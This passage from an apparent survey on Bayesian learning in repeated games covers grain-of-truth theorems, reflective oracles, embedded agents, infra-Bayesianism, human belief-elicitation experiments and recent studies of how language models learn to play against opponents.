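Leike and colleagues also considered players who do not know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Each has a prior over everything that might be producing their observations and payoffs. In this setting, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that the players learn to respond well to each other. In the counterexample, two players repeatedly play matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher therefore wins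 two rounds in three and the mismatcher wins one, although either could win every round by adapting to the other.

Each player has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to a world where any departure from the player's own script leads to a payoff of 0 forever. Suppose the mismatcher gives that world a probability of 3/4 and the true game 1/4. Departing from her script then gives her at most 1/4 a round on average, while following it always gives her at least 0.29 with a discount factor of 0.9. So she follows it, and because the results are then the same in both worlds, the probability she gives the false one stays at 3/4. Kalai and Lehrer's players cannot get stuck like this, because they know their own payoffs.

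Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, avoids the trap. Yueh and colleagues applied it to zero-sum games. The player draws a hypothesis about his whole environment and follows the best strategy for it long enough to cover most of the future he cares about. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 rounds cover 99 per cent of that future. The mismatcher's first draw would be the true game with probability 1/4, in which case she would depart from her script and discover that no disaster follows.

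If every player uses Thompson sampling over the oracle's class, then in any computable environment, and for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response to the others approaches 1. But an ε-best response only has to be close to the best a player can do from his present position. If the disastrous world were real, a Thompson sampler would very likely end up in it, and he would still meet this standard because nothing he did afterward could make any difference. Players reach this convergence by taking risks that are not worth taking given their own beliefs.

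### Bayesian players in known games

The 2016 paper also stated, without a full proof, that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem holds for exact Bayesians who know the game they are repeating. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their other results, including the one for Thompson sampling, cover any computable game in extensive form, a description that specifies who moves when and what each player sees. The strategies involved are limit computable.

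For repeated games, they construct a single strategy ζ within the class that dominates all the others, meaning that for every strategy π in the class there is a number c > 0 such that ζ gives every course of play at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects his opponent to play ζ therefore has a grain of truth, whichever strategy in the class she uses. In the simplest case, ζ is a weighted average of all the strategies in the class. The construction must also work for priors that a program can only approximate from below. For these priors, the program for ζ uses its own code to query the oracle about its own earlier predictions.

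If every player knows the game, expects the others to play ζ, and best-responds, then for any ε > 0 play eventually comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The others actually play best responses to ζ rather than ζ itself, but ζ covers these best responses because they are in the class.

The theorem does not specify how long this takes, but the limit that a grain of truth puts on bad forecasts gives some idea. A common choice of prior gives a program a weight of 1/2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. The expected number of rounds with a forecast error of 0.1 or more is then at most about 35 per bit, or about 350,000 for an opponent whose strategy takes 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte) to describe.

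Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, because some randomising strategies in the class lack the pure companion that his diversity condition requires. Wyeth and colleagues describe one that, in round t, asks the oracle what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Each deterministic program appears somewhere on the list, and the strategy never takes the same action as that program in the round with its number, so the program cannot be the companion. The evil twin also loses her advantage. She can ask the oracle the matcher's question, but in a tie her answer is random and independent of his.

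Foster and Young's theorem requires nature to draw payoffs from an interval, so that a player's forecast almost never makes her exactly indifferent. Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs, of which there are countably many. Their oracle also has some freedom in how it handles programs that never finish. This freedom affects the forecasts and can make the values of two actions exactly equal. This setting falls outside Foster and Young's theorem, so the results do not contradict each other. If nature drew payoffs from an interval, they would almost surely be uncomputable, and Wyeth and colleagues' theorem would not apply.

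### One oracle for everyone

The most doubtful assumption is that all the players consult the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they can disagree in borderline cases. Suppose two people meet on the narrow path, where they can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each runs a program that best-responds to the other's program. One oracle can consistently answer that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. If the two people consult different oracles, one keeps left, the other keeps right, and they block each other.

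In this example the oracle determines the equilibrium. In the learning theorem its role is less obvious, because the players still have to learn which strategies they face, but sharing an oracle guarantees that each player's prior includes the other's strategy. Whichever reflective oracle a player uses, he can learn to predict any opponent with a computable strategy, but he has no such guarantee against another Bayesian who uses a different oracle. The shared oracle therefore serves part of the purpose that the common prior served for Harsanyi and Aumann, and assuming it requires a similar justification.

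Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, but suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also argue that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. But real people could stop at different points, and then they would be using different oracles.

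### Agents who predict themselves

All these players keep their own choices separate from what they are trying to predict. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents decoupled, and contrast them with embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they are learning about. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent itself will act and how everything else will respond. The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence and updates on them as it does on its other observations.

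The difference matters when an agent might be facing a copy of itself, as when two AI systems built from the same model play each other. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The agents care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each assigns probability α to the other following exactly the same strategy, and otherwise treats the two strategies as independent draws from one distribution.

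Suppose both have defected in every round so far, and let m be the chance that a randomly drawn strategy would have done so. If the agents are copies, a single draw accounts for both records. If they are not, two separate draws had to turn out that way. The probability that the other is a copy is therefore

r = αm ÷ (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α ÷ (α + (1 − α)m)

Let c be the probability that an opponent who is not a copy will cooperate next. An agent that cooperates expects 2 × (r + (1 − r)c), because a copy would cooperate too. An agent that defects expects 1 + 2(1 − r)c. The difference is 2r − 1, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not a copy. In the table, α is 0.1 and m falls from 1 towards 0.05, with the remaining distance halving each round.

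| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 |

Both agents defect four times, then cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were below about 0.048, they would defect forever. If one of them ever saw the other act differently from itself, it would rule out the copy hypothesis and go back to defecting.

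Meulemans and colleagues call the outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking that action, and its beliefs match actual play. They prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to such equilibria in repeated games if their priors contain a grain of truth and give every history a positive probability. If the agents' beliefs about themselves and others are independent, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's. A stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, requires the agents to share a rule for what one agent's deviation would imply about the others. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated one. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who ignores the mediator's suggestion still expects the others to follow theirs.

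The idea draws partly on Spohn, who later developed the concept of dependency equilibrium, and it abandons Savage's separation of act and state. Savage uses the same P(s) for every act, but an embedded agent uses P(s | f), so the probabilities of the states can vary with the act f. The agent must also assign a probability to each of its own acts, including those it will never choose. Levi thought a person could not do this while deliberating.

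This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. The objection from the single prisoner's dilemma still applies, because an agent that defects at the last moment does not change what its copy does. But these agents have more evidence for their belief than two strangers would, since they have a record of identical choices. A prior that favours simple hypotheses also gives the copy hypothesis more weight from the start, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as much information to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

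A decoupled agent can end up cooperating in the same way if it does not know how the game works. It might consider a world in which its own action causes the other player to copy it. This belief is false, but nothing contradicts it while both agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn their payoffs, any combination of definite strategies is part of some subjective embedded equilibrium and of some ordinary subjective equilibrium. Dogmatic beliefs can support any such combination, so in that setting neither concept predicts behaviour without further assumptions about the prior.

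Meulemans and colleagues propose an extended reflective oracle and an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, to give embedded agents a grain of truth. The extended oracle answers questions about one universal forecast, which averages over all programs that can consult the oracle. It does not assign outputs to programs that never finish. But every agent must have the same prior, and each can ask the oracle only a limited number of questions before acting, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The reflective universal inductor removes an arbitrary feature of reflective oracles but requires the agents to share even more.

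### Beliefs that leave gaps

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, which drops the requirement that a prior contain the opponent's whole strategy. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the player chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set.

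In matching pennies, for instance, the matcher might consider the hypothesis that the mismatcher shows heads in every even round, and assume nothing about the odd rounds. Under this hypothesis he should show heads in even rounds and toss a coin in odd rounds. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, he averages 3/4 a round, whatever she does in the odd rounds. An ordinary Bayesian would also need a forecast for the odd rounds. If the mismatcher does show heads in every even round but chooses the odd ones by a process too complicated for him to represent, all his complete hypotheses are false, but the partial one is true and he can learn it from her past play.

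The theory needs no shared oracle, because no player has to represent an opponent as complex as himself. It gives up Savage's sure-thing principle, since a player who guards against the worst case may prefer a coin toss to a bet with unknown odds. Its guarantees are also weaker, since the matcher is assured only of the payoff implied by his true partial hypotheses, which can be far below what a correct forecast would earn him. In a coordination game, two players who each guard against the worst case may both choose at random and often fail to coordinate.

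## Do people and AI agents learn about opponents this way?

The players in these theorems are idealised, and some need devices nobody could build. Whether real players resemble them depends on whether they revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, whether they choose best responses to those beliefs, and whether their play reaches an equilibrium. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Two fictitious players, who count each other's moves, update by Bayes' rule and best-respond to each day's forecast, but on the narrow path they can still block each other forever. Two people who toss coins in matching pennies to avoid thinking are in equilibrium without having learned anything.

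### Asking people what they expect

Experimenters usually have to guess players' beliefs from the moves those players have seen. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, asked players to state their beliefs. In their main experiment, 28 students played this game for 60 rounds, each against the same opponent throughout. Player 1's payoff comes first.

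| | Player 2 plays green | Player 2 plays red |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Player 1 plays red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The payoffs always add up to 8, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In the only equilibrium, both choose green with probability 0.4.

Before each round, every player wrote down the probability that the opponent would choose each colour. A player who gave probability r to the colour her opponent then chose earned 10 × (1 − (1 − r)²) cents. Under this rule, a player earns the most on average by reporting her true belief. For example, if she thinks red is 70 per cent likely, she expects 7.9 cents if she says so and only 7 cents if she claims to be certain of red.

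The students' stated beliefs were very different from those of a fictitious player. They differed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. The students also changed their beliefs far more, by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next, with no sign of settling down. After 40 rounds, one more observation can shift a fictitious player's forecast by at most 1/41, or about 2 percentage points.

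This rules out one prior, but it doesn't show that the students broke Bayes' rule. Any way of forecasting an opponent is Bayesian for some prior, and a student who jumps from 0.9 to 0.2 may think her opponent likes to alternate. To test whether players update correctly, an experimenter would need to know which strategies they consider possible.

The students' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs about 75 per cent of the time, and to fictitious play beliefs about 55 per cent of the time. Random choices would be best responses 50 per cent of the time. Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge that a student might instead pick a colour for some other reason and then state a belief that justifies it. In that case the 75 per cent would show only that the students' stated beliefs agree with their choices.

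The students' beliefs weren't especially accurate either. They earned $4.26 on average for their forecasts, and would have earned $4.43 by reporting fictitious play beliefs. But in the game, best responses to their stated beliefs would have earned slightly more than best responses to fictitious play beliefs, 4.19 points a round against 4.15. Confident forecasts that turn out wrong score badly under the scoring rule, but the best response in the game depends only on whether the forecast for green is above or below 0.4.

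In equilibrium, both players would choose red 60 per cent of the time. Player 1s chose it 52 per cent of the time and player 2s 54 per cent. In another version, where students met a random opponent each round and were not asked for their beliefs, the figures were 57 and 66 per cent. Averages can be close to equilibrium even when individual rounds are not. A player in equilibrium would put the chance of red at 0.6 every round, but the forecasts players reported swung from round to round.

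### Learning without beliefs

A person might learn to play well without forecasting anybody. In reinforcement learning, players repeat whatever has paid off. The experience-weighted attraction model, or EWA, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, combines this idea with belief learning. Each action has a score, its attraction, and players choose actions with higher attractions more often. After round t, the attraction of an action becomes

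A(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A(t − 1) + credit] / N(t), where N(t) = ρ × N(t − 1) + 1

N measures how much experience the player has, and φ and ρ determine how fast old attractions and old experience fade. The credit for the action he chose is the payoff he received, and the credit for any other action is δ times the payoff it would have brought.

Suppose player 1 chooses green and player 2 chooses red. Player 1 earns 3 but would have earned 5 by choosing red. If δ is 0, green gets a credit of 3 and red gets nothing, so he learns only from the payoff he received. If δ is 1, green still gets 3 and red gets 5, its payoff against the move his opponent made. When δ is 1 and φ equals ρ, each action's attraction equals its expected payoff given the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, with older moves counting less. If φ and ρ are both 1, all past moves count equally, as in fictitious play. This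 kind of belief learning is therefore a special case of the model, although the model has no explicit beliefs.

Nyarko and Schotter fitted these models to each student separately. The table gives the average squared error of each model's predictions of the students' own choices. Always predicting one half would score 0.25.

| Model | Same opponent throughout | New opponent each round |
|---|---|---|
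| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Counts in which older moves fade | 0.206 | 0.182 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| Reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.235 |

When students faced the same opponent throughout, their stated beliefs gave a smaller error than EWA for 22 of the 28, although EWA has seven adjustable numbers per person. The companion paper *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* adds that stated beliefs are much better at predicting how people's behaviour changes from one round to the next.

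The comparison favors the stated-belief model, however, because it uses beliefs the student wrote down moments before choosing, while EWA uses only the record of play. Among models restricted to that record, EWA did best, and counts with fading beat it for only 5 of the 28 students. People seem to act on expectations, but nobody in this experiment could derive those expectations from the play they had seen.

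Asking people for their beliefs may also change those beliefs. Nyarko and Schotter found little sign of this when they repeated their experiment without asking. But Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found that asking did alter play in a repeated matching pennies game with uneven payoffs. In the published version of their paper, *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, the effect appeared only in early rounds and only for players whose own payoffs were very uneven. It did not appear when players just named the move they expected, without payment for accuracy. Beliefs inferred from opponents' past moves could also predict choices better than stated beliefs, the opposite of Nyarko and Schotter's result. The evidence that people respond to their beliefs is therefore fairly good, but it is much less clear that asking is the best way to find out what they believe.

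### A theorem for language models

Language models choose each word by drawing from a probability distribution, so they do not reliably pick the best option even when they can identify it. Kang (2026) adapts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to such players in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, where "zero-shot" means that the models get no special training for the games.

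Kang's player uses posterior sampling. He has a finite set of strategies that his opponent might be using, draws one from his posterior, and plays a best response to it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who assigns 90 per cent probability to his opponent cooperating until provoked, and 10 per cent to her always defecting, would defect one time in ten.

Kang shows that the loss from this shrinks as the player learns. A second, independent draw from the posterior can stand for the opponent's true strategy. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the player loses nothing when the two draws agree and at most 1 when they differ, so his expected loss, by his own beliefs, is at most the chance that they differ. That chance is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 in the example and about 0.02 at 99 per cent confidence.

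The conclusion is much like Kalai and Lehrer's: for any ε > 0, play eventually stays within ε of that of some ε-Nash equilibrium. To apply the theorem to players who sample, Kang assumes:

- The opponent's actual strategy is on the player's menu.
- The record of play eventually leaves almost all the probability on strategies that pose the same decision problem as the true one.
- The player carries out the plan he has drawn.
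- For at least one player, Norman's M*, the most he can be sure of from a definite action, is no lower than his minmax payoff.

The last condition excludes matching pennies. It also excludes Nyarko and Schotter's game, where M* is 3 for each player and the minmax payoffs are 4.2 and 3.8.

Kang also addresses the objection that each player is learning about someone who keeps changing. The usual Bayesian reply is that each player should learn the other's whole strategy, which stays fixed while the actions change. Kang adds that a player's probabilities over the opponent's strategies need not settle. They can keep shifting among strategies that lead to the same play, and small changes in a forecast do not matter when one option is clearly better than the rest.

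This reply is sound against the objection as stated, but it depends entirely on which strategies are on the menu. His opponent also plans responses to a menu of strategies, so a short list of simple strategies will probably leave out her actual rule. Adding her rule starts the loop that Leike and colleagues needed a reflective oracle to escape.

### Reaching equilibrium with help

Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, playing against a copy of itself. The two copies played five games: a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, the prisoner's dilemma, a contest between two firms over price promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a market in which a seller chooses a good's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. Each game lasted 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every further round.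 Kang ran each set-up 20 times.

The model played in three ways. It chose an action directly, predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, or used a planner. With the planner, the model only named the opponent's strategy from a list. Ordinary code then simulated the possible replies and picked the best one.

In rounds 190 to 200, all three methods reached some equilibrium action every time in every game, except that the model choosing directly never did in the market game. This is a lenient test, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count in the prisoner's dilemma. A harder test is whether the players followed one particular cooperative pattern, such as the two firms taking turns to run promotions. The table shows how often they did so in the same rounds, in percentages.

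| Game | Direct choice | Predict, then choose | Planner | Planner, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0 | 0 | 100 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 72.7 |
| Promotions | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 79.1 |
| Market | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75.0 |

In the last column, the players did not know the payoffs and saw only noisy samples of their own.

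These differences are striking, but they are little evidence of whether the model learns or best-responds. In the harder test, the prompt told the model to strongly expect its opponent to follow the cooperative pattern. If both copies followed it from the start, neither had any reason to revise its belief. The code computed the best responses. The score counted only the actions taken, so it did not measure whether the players would have punished a defection, as a cooperative equilibrium requires. The experiment does show that a language model with a shared expectation can sustain cooperation with the help of a planner, but not without one.

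### Updating and responding against a fixed opponent

Kang relies on earlier research suggesting that language models learn from examples in a roughly Bayesian way when the source of the examples does not change. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested this with three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in repeated two-action games against opponents whose action probabilities never changed. They asked the models for their beliefs and also trained linear formulas to estimate the opponent's strategy from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

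In the test of updating, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, so Bayes' rule gave an exact change in the odds after every move. If one type plays A 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, each A should double the odds of the first type. The beliefs decoded from Llama's activations changed by about the right amount in early rounds, but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and the required changes in the models' decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value, even though the opponent was fixed and the record short, which should have made updating easy.

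The models also made poor use of what they had learned. Sobotka and colleagues ran 1,000 games with random payoffs and calculated what each model would have earned by best-responding to its own decoded belief. In about 95 per cent of games, this was more than the model earned from its actual play. Llama captured only 34 per cent of the possible gain over choosing at random. Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less decisive when B was best.

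A model may not use a decoded belief when it chooses, even though a formula can extract it. But the same gap appeared when Sobotka and colleagues used the beliefs the models stated. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Against an opponent who learns

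Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used opponents that adapt. Their game, hide-and-seek with two hiding places, is matching pennies with the seeker as the matcher. The simplest learning opponent estimates how often the model picks each place. A more advanced one assumes it faces a learner of that kind, and the most advanced in the main tests assumes it faces the second kind. Because these opponents are programs, Xie and colleagues knew their exact beliefs in every round.

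A player who tossed a coin would break even on average against any of these opponents. In 50-round matches against the most advanced one, Qwen2.5 72B lost an average of 13 points as seeker and 16 as hider. The much smaller 3B version lost 5 and 11. These models played far from equilibrium and predictably enough for a learning program to exploit them.

Xie and colleagues then used recorded games to find out where GPT-5.4 went wrong. Given the opponent's exact updating rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rules, it had to infer from the record what the opponent expected it to do, and the squared error of its estimates was about twice what it would have been if it had always answered one half. It chose the better hiding place in 36 of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimates, and in 52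 when Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent expected.

The 54 decisions come from only six games, and choosing well requires only knowing which place is more likely. Still, GPT-5.4 had a different weakness from the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested. Those models had good information about a fixed opponent but failed to act on it. GPT-5.4 acted well on good information but could not extract it from the behaviour of an opponent who was learning about GPT-5.4. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may do better at both.

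A model can also win more without understanding its opponent any better. Xie and colleagues trained the small Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves. Against the most advanced opponent, its average result as seeker improved from a loss of 13.5 points a match to a gain of 2.3. But when questioned, a version trained on similar examples still reported the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess of one half would have.
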